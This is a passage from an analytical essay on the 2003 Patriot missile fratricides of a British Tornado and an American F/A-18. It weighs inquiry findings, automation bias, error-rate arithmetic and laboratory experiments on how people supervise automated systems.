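Hawley's reconstruction also differs from the official summary on whether the false track came from White's aircraft. Central Command wrote that the batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007 and 2011. In 2017 he instead wrote that nothing was at the place where the computer showed a missile. The two interceptors were PAC-3s, which use their own seekers in the last part of their flight. On this view, they reached the predicted point, searched for a ballistic missile that was not there, and found White's F/A-18 instead.

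Postol's analysis offers some support. He said the missiles had made large course corrections to reach the jets and had locked on to objects flying very different paths from their intended targets. He also proposed that interference had created false targets, which the computer matched with real aircraft nearby. If so, both versions would be partly true, because the track would have combined a real jet with false data about its motion.

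What the crew could have done depends on which explanation is correct. If the track was White's jet, mislabeled, its speed would probably have revealed the error, as it seems to have done for the other F/A-18. If the track was purely a product of interference, its speed might have looked right for a missile, and nothing on the screen would have connected the shot with the aircraft it hit. Hawley never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. According to Riggs, the soldiers celebrated when their screens showed that they had destroyed a missile.

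Investigators could not replay the engagement because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night, Riggs reported. Soldiers had complained for some time about breakdowns and a shortage of spare parts. There is no equivalent of the Vincennes tapes for the F/A-18 shootdown, so much of the public record consists of official summaries and people's recollections.

### A mistaken decision and an unintended launch

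The day after White's death, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. Similar doubt could have saved the Tornado by giving the Patriot crew that shot it down a reason to wait. That crew fired deliberately, relying on a wrong symbol.

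It would have done less to save White. By Hawley's account, the tactical director gave an order that he understood as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once a launcher was ready. The director could have strongly doubted the track and still given the same order, because he thought the decision to fire was still to come.

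## What the inquiries found about the Patriot crews

Three groups of investigators looked into why nobody had stopped the launches. An Army board of inquiry examined both shootdowns, and the Army classified its reports. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, ran a task force on Patriot from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of its findings. The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, began studying the crews in 2004. The investigators largely agree that the crews trusted incorrect information on their screens because their training had taught them to, and that they had very little else in the shelter to check it against.

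The agreement among the inquiries is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were not independent. Hawley's team read the Army board's documents, and the public knows the board's criticisms mainly through phrases Hawley chose to quote. He had warned of the same problem in 1992, so he may have been more likely to notice passages that supported his view. The task force heard from a wider range of people, including Air Force investigators, Central Command and Raytheon, so its support for his view is stronger evidence.

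### Poor IFF, isolated batteries and an automatic protocol

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft. So each crew was doing its assigned job against a target the computer had misclassified, not trying to pick out an enemy aircraft among friendly ones.

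The task force judged the missile defense a substantial success. It was sure of eight of the nine interceptions and thought the ninth probable, while the U.S. Army counted all nine. For the friendly-fire shootdowns, the task force found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", so it listed contributing shortfalls without saying how much each had mattered.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). The encrypted Mode 4 "performed very poorly", which surprised nobody because it had also done so in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly. It wanted the problem fixed and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft as further protection.

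Another shortfall was the isolation of Patriot batteries. The task force found that the links and software for matching tracks among Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships were "simply not there", though people tend to assume that these systems share their tracks. A battery "can be very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection, and in some cases even that connection was weak. This describes the Tornado crew well, but it fits the F/A-18 case less well, because that battery was in touch with its battalion, which also believed the aircraft was a missile. Neither crew had a view from a different kind of sensor.

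The task force also criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software. Such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. It asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises", according to an extract from the full report reproduced in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006).

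The recommendation is sensible, but the task force also expected aircraft and missiles to attack at the same time in future wars. Crews would then have more ambiguous tracks to judge and less time for each.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The arithmetic behind the complaint about the automatic protocol starts with the risk to a single flight:

41,000 sorties ÷ 2 wrongful shootdowns = 20,500 sorties per error

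Few machines that people use every day are this reliable, and a test with a few hundred friendly flights would probably have found no error at all. But real missiles were so rare that the two errors made up a large part of what American crews fired at:

2 wrongful engagements ÷ (9 correct + 2 wrongful) ≈ 18 percent

Suppose the Army had wanted no more than 1 percent of its engagements to be wrong. With nine real missiles, it could have afforded only 0.09 of a wrongful engagement, or about one in every 11 wars like this one:

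0.09 ÷ (9 + 0.09) ≈ 1 percent

41,000 sorties ÷ 0.09 ≈ 450,000 sorties per error

The computer and crew together would have had to be about 22 times as reliable at not firing on friendly aircraft, without missing any more missiles.

These calculations give every sortie the same chance of an error, although many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others crossed the view of several. They also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when batteries share a design and perhaps interfere with each other, and that the crews would have engaged the same nine missiles whatever the error rate. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one error per 5,700 sorties to one per 170,000. The table shows what those rates would mean in this war and in a hypothetical one with the same flights but 198 enemy missiles.

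| Sorties per wrongful engagement | Expected wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties | Share wrong with 9 missiles | Share wrong with 198 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,700 | 7.2 | 44% | 3.5% |
| 20,500 | 2 | 18% | 1% |
| 170,000 | 0.24 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% | 0.05% |

With nine enemy missiles, even the lowest rate of wrong engagements in the 95 percent range is above the 1 percent target. If the enemy had fired 198 missiles and the same two jets had been shot down, the observed rate would have met the target. The share of wrong engagements therefore depends on how much the enemy fires as well as on the quality of the system.

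The Defense Science Board also noted that about 60 Patriot units watched the 41,000 flights, which created millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. With that many sightings, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen occasionally.

The 18 percent figure combines two kinds of engagement with different results. American crews fired at ten tracks that the computer had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were real. They also fired at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. Because Iraq's aircraft were grounded, nearly every warning of an anti-radiation missile was bound to be false, the exception being the American missile fired by the F-16. *Machine Failing* gives a higher figure, 3 friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 incident. That is a fair count of accidents involving Patriot, but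 it doesn't measure wrongful launches, since the battery never fired in the F-16 incident.

The crews could not have been expected to know the odds. On 23 March nobody could tell how many missiles Iraq would fire, and commanders had prepared for many more than nine. But nobody had taught the crews that the odds mattered, and that they should trust the same symbol more during a barrage than on a quiet night when many friendly jets were returning.

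### The laboratory's chain of causes

The laboratory's study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss. According to Hawley, Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

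Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had got itself into a position where the two incidents could happen, rather than have the incidents themselves analyzed again. In the summer and fall of 2004 the team read inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews at work. They briefed Vane that October, and Hawley later published their answer as a chain of causes.

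Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, which the team called "undisciplined automation". Nobody had worked out exactly what the remaining job was, whether people could do it, how to train them for it, or how their part affected the reliability of the whole system. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, the published version of the 1992 paper, explained why leftover tasks make a bad job. The tasks may not fit together, and an operator who cannot see the logic connecting them has trouble picturing how the system gets from radar data to a decision. In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues described the result as a "Catch-22". Designers give a decision to the computer because they think it will make the decision better than a person would, but then keep a person there to overrule it when it decides badly.

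The crews also did not know which errors the computer was likely to make, because the Army had not told them about the misclassifications found in prewar tests. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons quoted in *Machine Failing*, says testers had identified the risk that the system would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley saw one way findings of this kind get lost. When an Army test exposes a fault in equipment, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it, but if the fault is in training or procedures, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible and cannot make them respond. His observation is only indirect evidence of what happened in the 1990s.

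Training did not prepare crews for surprises because it consisted largely of drills. The Army board criticized "rote drills" that left out "the exercise of high-level judgment" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and colleagues also objected to instructors grading tasks one by one. That works for setting up a launcher, where the steps come in a fixed order, but in an air battle the next step depends on what has just appeared on the screen.

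The branch then put inexperienced people in the positions that required the most judgment. Hawley and colleagues cited an estimate that reaching even an entry level of expertise in any complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. That practice has to be supervised, but much of what they saw in Patriot units was closer to free play, with nobody there to correct mistakes. Hawley also wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the Army's personnel system made it difficult to keep people in one job long enough to become competent. Some of the turnover he saw came from fighting two wars at once, so turnover may have been worse after 2003 than before.

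According to the laboratory, these conditions produced automation bias, and crews treated the computer's classification as final. The Army board saw the same attitude among developers as well as users, and called it a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

The military calls the human part in firing decisions "positive human control". Hawley and colleagues defined it as deciding whether to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem solving, rather than going along with the machine. By that standard, a crew could authorize every launch by hand and still not be in control. Hawley later complained that in practice officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

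### How well the chain fits

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looks for the sources of automation bias in users, technical design and organizations. The laboratory put most of the weight on design and organization, where its evidence is strongest because tests, training standards and assignment practices leave records. There is less evidence about what the crews were thinking. Hawley wrote that his team interviewed "knowledgeable personnel" around Fort Bliss, but does not say that these included anyone who had fired. He also described the model as a broad, conceptual explanation of the incidents that does not go through what each operator did.

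The chain can also explain only why a crew was unlikely to catch an error, not why an error occurred on those two nights. The crews that destroyed nine real missiles came from the same force, with the same doctrine and much the same training, and their trust in the computer gave the right result. Hawley accepted this limitation, writing that his field is very good at predicting the kinds of mistakes people will make with a system but very weak at predicting how many or when.

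It also fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol, believed it and fired. There are two accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy. According to that report, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This would be a clear case of automation bias. Hawley describes a different failure, in which the tactical director had not yet meant to fire. The director may have trusted the track too much, but the missiles launched because of a misunderstanding about the mode.

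Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, and Hawley were both in a position to know. Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot's performance, and Hawley had talked to the Army's investigators. Hawley's version is perhaps a little more credible because Lewis's would fit Hawley's own theory better. Hawley's version is still consistent with his criticism of training, since a director who does not know what his order will do has not learned the system well enough.

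### Individual error

The simplest alternative explanation is that particular people made bad mistakes. The Army board leaned toward this view when it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who did not abort the missiles fired at the F/A-18. Hawley's charge of hindsight bias is a fair objection, because every sign of a false track stands out once an investigator knows the track was false.

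It was also awkward for the board to find that the Army trained crews to too low a standard and then propose reprimanding an officer for failing to do something that needed unusual skill.

Hawley overstated his defense of the crews, though. He wrote that in both incidents they did what they had been trained to do, while Central Command found that the battalion's staff had violated the procedures for bringing a battery to launch status. Both statements could be true if the crews were trained to act quickly even though the written procedures required care. And if the television account of the other F/A-18 is right, a crew with the same kind of equipment checked the flight data and did not fire, so the check was possible, at least with more time.

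Even so, individual error doesn't explain much. Two different crews fired on friendly jets within eleven days. Hawley reported that during the 2006 test of new Patriot software, with different crews, simulated fratricides and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent". He gave no numbers, and he thought the test crews had been badly prepared, but he thought the crews in Iraq had been badly prepared too. A reprimand might have made one officer more careful, but the next director would still have had the same console and training.

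### Normal accidents

Hawley and Scharre described the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for inevitable failures in complex, fast-moving systems. Patriot fits that description because its software had grown with every upgrade and a crew had at most about a minute to act on a classification.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding tested this explanation on each incident. He thought it fit the F/A-18 shootdown best, because radars operating close together apparently produced false missile tracks that designers would have had trouble predicting. He thought it fit the Tornado shootdown poorly, because pilots and Patriot operators knew well that the system had trouble telling friend from foe.

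Ding may have conceded too much about the F/A-18 shootdown. Even if designers could not have foreseen the error in the 1990s, crews in Kuwait had reportedly been seeing false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion, so by April 2003 an error of this general kind was no longer a surprise to the Army.

The base-rate calculation shows that some error was very likely given millions of chances, but not that a rate of one in 20,500 was inevitable. Hawley did not treat the rate as fixed. He spent years trying to improve training, and he wrote that specialists are fairly good at telling designers how to avoid such errors. Perrow's theory is a useful warning against expecting perfection from any crew, but it is less help in deciding which of the known faults the Army should have corrected.

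### Ding's account of the software

Ding's own explanation starts in 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernize Patriot's software. He argues that the developers followed the waterfall model, as they had with Aegis. He quotes Hawley, who recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." User tests exposed the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the interface anyway. Ding also cites congressional auditors, who found that in earlier rounds of development the Army had gone ahead with production despite major problems in tests.

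This account explains well why the crews had such a poor tool. An automatic mode that gives people few chances to intervene is a basic design choice, and it is hard to undo after late testing. *Machine Failing* suggests that, through earlier and more frequent contact with users, Raytheon could have learned that crews needed classification rules they could adapt to the missiles an enemy actually had. The RAF board wanted similar rules for anti-radiation missiles.

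Ding is less convincing when he doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk substantially, because they had very little time and information with which to override the computer. He uses the British figure of about one minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which might have given an experienced operator time to question the track. He may be right if the crew had less than ten seconds, as Hawley reported.

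The waterfall model also does not explain why nobody warned the crews. Rewriting the classification software would have taken years and a new contract, but the Army could have described the software's known errors on a page of the training manual without either. The Army's failure to do so is part of the laboratory's chain, not of Raytheon's development process.

The two accounts are therefore easier to combine than to choose between. The software explains why a false missile appeared and why the crew had so few ways to question it, while training and staffing explain why the crew did not use them. The accounts also share much of their evidence, because Ding relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case.

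### The false alarms that crews refused

The most direct test of all these explanations would be to measure how often Patriot crews caught the computer's mistakes:

veto rate = false alarms that crews refused ÷ all false alarms that crews could have refused

Nobody can calculate what share of false alarms the Patriot crews rejected in 2003, because the inquiries recorded the two that ended in a launch but there is no comparable record of the ones that crews rejected. Two shootdowns could mean that crews rejected half of four false alarms or 99 percent of 200.

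The surviving evidence comes mostly from the embedded reporter and his unnamed sources: the near miss in Kuwait that a Raytheon employee interrupted, the battery that did not fire on the second F/A-18, and the 15 false missiles that one battery ignored the day after White's death. These cases can't yield a meaningful veto rate. Counting only the last two would give 16 refusals against 2 launches, or 89 percent, but the 15 tracks appeared together and may have had a single cause, and the crew ignored them because it had just shot down a friendly jet. There is even less evidence for 1991, since Hawley had only anecdotes about close calls.

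A wrongful launch leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry, but a crew's refusal to fire leaves no record unless someone writes it down or a recorder is running. None of the recorders worked in the battalion that shot down White. Some false alarms also ended without any human judgment. The computer could reclassify a track by itself, or a launcher on standby could prevent a shot that the crew would have allowed. Neither case counts as a veto, although an outside observer could not tell it from one.

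How much the crews' trust in the system was to blame depends on what share of the false alarms they refused. If they refused almost every one, they were more skeptical than the Army board and the laboratory believed, and the main problem was the number of false alarms the system gave them. If they refused hardly any, the criticism of their training is, if anything, too mild. To find out, the Army would have needed a log of every track that Patriot was ready to engage, showing what the crew did and what the object turned out to be.

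## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Researchers can count the false alarms that people reject in a laboratory, because they plant the errors themselves. Psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1940s, first on people watching for rare signals and later on people supervising automated systems. The results can be used to test Hawley's claim that people are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. He thought reliable supervision of a complex system was "an unreasonable performance expectation".

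In experiments, people catch most errors when monitoring the system is their only job and errors are fairly common. They do much worse when they have other work to do or when the system's instructions are wrong.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a "clock test". His subjects watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. In most later experiments, the whole decline came within 20 to 35 minutes.

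This decline often happens because people become more reluctant to report signals, rather than because their attention fades. A person who reports nothing may have missed the signal, or may have seen something and wanted more evidence before reporting it. Psychologists tell the two apart by counting false reports as well as misses. In many experiments, both correct and false reports became rarer over time, which means that people had grown more reluctant to report but could still see about as well as before.

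That reluctance can be reasonable. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a watcher should report a signal only if the evidence is this many times likelier with a signal present than without one:

threshold = (moments without a signal ÷ moments with a signal) × (cost of a false report ÷ cost of a miss)

If one moment in 100 contains a signal and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for reporting it is 99. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false report, the threshold falls to 1. People who learn on the job that signals are rare will therefore miss more of them, even when wide awake, unless they also know that a miss is much worse than a false report.

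The Army studied this problem at Fort Bliss two decades before Patriot entered service. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) described 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 lamps that lit up in turn, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. Trainees who worked alone for 90 minutes without a rest missed more failures after the first half hour, while those who got a ten-minute break every half hour kept detecting them at an almost constant high rate. In one experiment comparing displays, trainees caught 82.2 percent of the signals on the ring of lamps and 94.9 percent on a meter whose needle swung clearly to one side.

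So the decline is easy to produce and, for a simple task, fairly easy to prevent. It explains little about the Patriot shootdowns, because a tired watcher misses things, whereas both crews noticed the false missile on their screens and acted on it within about a minute.

### Supervising a system that is usually right

Supervisors of automation mostly watch for the computer's failures, and they usually have other work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simulated cockpit display with three tasks. The participants kept a moving target centered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. The participants had to catch the faults it missed, and they knew it was not completely reliable. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For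 one group, the computer caught a constant number, 14 for some participants and 9 for others. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable computer were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those with the consistent computer were catching far fewer. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the group that had used the consistent computer improved but never matched the other group.

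The researchers called this complacency, meaning that people had stopped checking a system that always behaved the same way. Rational trust would explain only part of it, because a computer that misses 7 faults in 16 needs much more checking than one that misses 2, yet people supervised both about equally badly. Some of the neglect may also have come from following instructions, since the researchers had told participants that the computer would handle the gauges and that they should focus on the other two tasks.

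Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. The first appears to be this one. When the gauges were the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The participants who did badly could evidently do the job, but when they had three tasks, they neglected the one the computer was already doing.

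### Following wrong advice

In those experiments, the computer failed to flag a problem. A Patriot crew instead faced a display that showed a threat that wasn't there. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a similar cockpit simulator. Half worked with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press, and half worked without one. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Those using it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

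| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. In that total, students without an aid seem to get full credit for the events where the aid gave bad advice, because they had no such advice to follow.

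The students with the aid refused an average of only 2.08 of the six wrong instructions, or about 35 percent. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid also made them worse at noticing events that they could have seen for themselves. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the students without an aid missed 0.18.

Even so, they scored better overall. A student who always obeyed the aid, and did nothing when it was silent, would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The students who supervised it averaged 88.67, an improvement of less than one event. They corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong.

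Relying on the aid made sense for a student who wanted a high total, since every event counted the same. In air defense, a habit that raises the average score can still be bad, because one uncaught error can kill a friendly crew.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought its instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who said the aid had let them hand off responsibility for the tasks made more errors. A crew can therefore doubt a computer and still fail to check it, because checking takes effort when people are busy with something else.

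### Lost awareness, short time and shared data

Hawley also attributed poor supervision to what he called loss of situation awareness. Operators who only watch have a weaker grasp of what is going on, so when something goes wrong they must work out the situation before they can act. CSET cites research consistent with this, in which people using driver-assistance systems ignored warnings and took longer to react to emergencies.

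The cockpit experiments are less clear. In another part of the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back. The people supervising had noticed only 25 to 50 percent of the small irregularities in the automated task, depending on the task, but they did it about as well by hand afterward as before. Ten minutes may be too short for people to lose track of a task, and a joystick task needs little background knowledge, whereas a Patriot operator who takes over has to know which friendly aircraft are due back and from where.

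Shortage of time can defeat even a supervisor who is alert and well informed. In Skitka's experiment, an out-of-range gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, about the longest time Hawley thought the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had. Students without an aid still responded to nearly all of the six events that the aid failed to announce to the other students. Ten seconds was enough to read a gauge and press a button, but judging whether a track is flying like a missile or like an aircraft takes longer.

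A person who has time and looks carefully will still miss an error if the check relies on the same faulty data. Skitka's students had gauges that were never wrong, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had little except evidence that the computer had already used. The chance of catching an error is therefore the product of two things:

share of errors caught = share that a sound check could reveal × share of those that the person catches

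Suppose, for illustration, that a sound check existed for half of the errors. If the crew caught 35 percent of those, as the students did, they would catch about 18 percent of all the errors. Training alone could not raise that above 50 percent, because even a perfectly diligent crew would miss the errors that had no sound check.

### What helped, and by how much

Researchers have tried many remedies. The table also includes a third group, Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who tested airline-type pilots in a simulator with modern electronic displays.

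| Remedy | Tested by | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute break every half hour | Bergum and Lehr | Detection stayed almost level for 90 minutes | Breaks added little for pairs who already had a supervisor |
| Two people watching together | Bergum and Lehr; Skitka | Pairs who could discuss the signals kept a high joint score for 90 minutes | Skitka found no benefit from a busy second person |
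| Visits from an officer or sergeant | Bergum and Lehr | Detection was higher throughout a 135-minute watch | Detection still fell after the start |
| 20 cents gained per signal caught and lost per miss | Bergum and Lehr | Detection rose for the first 20 minutes | The gain vanished, and performance later fell below that of unpaid trainees |
| Explaining how people err with automation | Skitka | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6 | Missed events did not fall |
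| An order or an on-screen prompt to verify | Skitka | Nothing significant | Both kinds of error continued |
| Making pilots accountable for their performance | Mosier and colleagues | Nothing significant | Both kinds of error continued |

The explanation of automation bias is the most useful of these for air defense, because it reduced the kind of error that the Patriot crews made. Skitka tested it in a second experiment with 144 students. One group was told that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, and was ordered to verify every instruction. These students vetoed 57 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 36 percent for students with ordinary training. Students who were given only the order did not do significantly better than the ordinary group, so the explanation seems to have made the difference. The remedy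 is simple, but students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and the experiment did not test how long the benefit lasted.

The two results on working in pairs conflict less than they seem to. At Fort Bliss, both trainees only had to watch the lamps, and one could catch what the other missed. Skitka gave the second student 75 multiplication problems during the flights, and both students saw the same wrong instruction on the same screen. A second person helps if they have time to look and don't start from the machine's conclusion. The scores of trainees who shared a booth but worked separately were also correlated (0.71 in one experiment and 0.77 in another), so even two attentive people are less independent than they appear.

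Supervision worked at Fort Bliss, where a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant came into the booth about four times and pointed out the signals a trainee had missed. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots did no better when the researchers imposed accountability on them. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it had been imposed, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they went back over their results, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. An organization cannot count on making people feel accountable by announcing that they will answer for their mistakes.

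The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signs that had not been there but would have fitted their decisions. This gives some support to the Navy's explanation of why crew aboard Vincennes reported a descent. It shows that trained aviators can sincerely recall evidence that did not exist, though not that this happened aboard the cruiser.

Hawley wanted crews to train on hard cases in which the computer is wrong. The closest laboratory evidence is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better at spotting rare ones. Bergum and Lehr looked for the same benefit in 80 trainees and found no significant effect. In another experiment the chapter describes, detection became nearly effortless after several hundred practice trials, and performance no longer declined during a watch. This supports drills, which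 Hawley and the Army board criticized, but only for recognizing a signal that always looks the same, and a false missile track can look exactly like a real one.

Putting the raw data on the screen was not enough to make people catch the machine's errors either. Skitka's students could see the correct readings throughout and still followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions. The Navy's TADMUS display went further by sparing the operator the work of finding and comparing the evidence.

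### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. After seeing a normally reliable system fail, they may distrust it. Frequent false alarms have the same effect, and they are hard to avoid when the real event is rare. The Patriot officers who ignored 15 missile tracks after the F/A-18 shootdown would have been just as suspicious of a real attack.

The largest experiment on the subject is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which a political science journal published in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of partly or fully obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then saw a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change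 the answer.

Willingness to switch to the AI's answer rose and then fell with familiarity with AI. People who had heard the least about AI switched 19 percent of the time, those in the middle up to 29 percent, and the most familiar 22 percent. On a broader index that also covered knowledge and experience, the rates from lowest to highest were 20, 25 and 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that complete novices are wary, people with a little knowledge are overconfident in the machine, and those who know more rely on it about as much as they should.

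The first two parts of that account fit the figures, but the main measure does not fully support the third. That measure counts every change of answer alike, whether the person switched to a correct recommendation or a wrong one, so a low rate of switching among experts could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

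People gave way to the advice more often than the percentages suggest. By design, about half of the recommendations were wrong. With only two possible answers, such advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, however good that person is:

23% of answers changed overall ÷ 50% of answers contradicted = 46%

Assuming people changed their answers only when contradicted, they gave in nearly half the time when a human or AI adviser no more accurate than a coin toss disagreed with them. They could not have known how inaccurate the adviser was, because the survey described each one only as extensively tested or still in testing. Calling the AI extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. General statements about a system's reliability may therefore do little to adjust people's trust in it. A display that shows the system's confidence in each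 judgment might do more.

People also switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### Students, surveys and trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft with decision aids, and they see no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently. Their practice rounds cast doubt on this. With clear pictures and no time limit, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, more than a trained operator would. The survey is consistent with this, since respondents who did better in practice switched their answers slightly less.

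Skill does not remove the problem, however. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA experiment also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, and the pilots tested by Mosier and colleagues made both kinds of error. These were professional pilots who knew their instruments far better than any student. Trained crews therefore probably make the kinds of mistakes found in the laboratory.

The rates are much less likely to carry over. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, and the computer in the complacency experiment missed at least two faults every ten minutes. In Iraq, Patriot crews fired wrongly about once for every 20,500 sorties. Even if false tracks were much more common than wrongful shots, an operator could go for months without seeing one, and the more reliable the machine, the less practice its operators would get at catching errors. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency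 would still be a danger at a reliability of 99 percent or more, but the highest level they tested was 87.5 percent.

Real crews know that lives depend on their decisions, so they also have more reason to pay attention than the students, who were working for course credit. More motivation might raise the veto rate, though at Fort Bliss paying people to try harder helped for only 20 minutes.

Fear, however, probably makes a crew more likely to obey the machine. A Patriot crew that wrongly ignored an anti-radiation missile could have been killed by it. None of these experiments gave people a comparable reason to obey, since a student who wrongly ignored the aid lost one point out of 100.

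## Changes to Patriot, and how the Navy supervises Aegis

### The loss of firing authority

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This order was the first response to the shootdowns because new software and better training would take years. Hawley wrote that it "took Patriot out of the fight".

The problem was time. At the speeds and ranges of 1991, a crew had about 58 seconds between detecting a Scud and its last usual chance to engage, at 10 miles. Under the new order, a battery's request had to go up through its battalion to an Air Force controller, and the answer had to come back down. Suppose each of those four messages takes ten seconds and the controller needs 15 seconds to decide:

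(4 × 10 seconds) + 15 seconds = 55 seconds

Even if the crew had sent the request the moment the missile appeared, it would have three seconds left. A satellite warning could let the controller approve a shot earlier, but the Air Force would then be approving it before anyone had a track to check.

No Patriot unit fired again during the invasion, so the order prevented another fratricide. It did no harm only because Patriot did not need to stop any more ballistic missiles, which Hawley attributed to luck. In 2017 he wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over every Patriot shot. He did not explain how the two services would handle a missile that left no time to ask for permission.

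### The 2006 software and the fire coordination center

The Army's main technical response was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. With it, the Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post, which Hawley compared to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, its staff would take over firing decisions from the crews in the battery's shelter and the battalion's control center. The Army was conceding that "two people inside a van," in a phrase Hawley quoted, could no longer run an engagement.

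A larger team with a wider view might have recognized the Tornado as one of a returning pair. But the center also involved more people in the decision to fire, so the Army had to show that the team could decide quickly as well as correctly.

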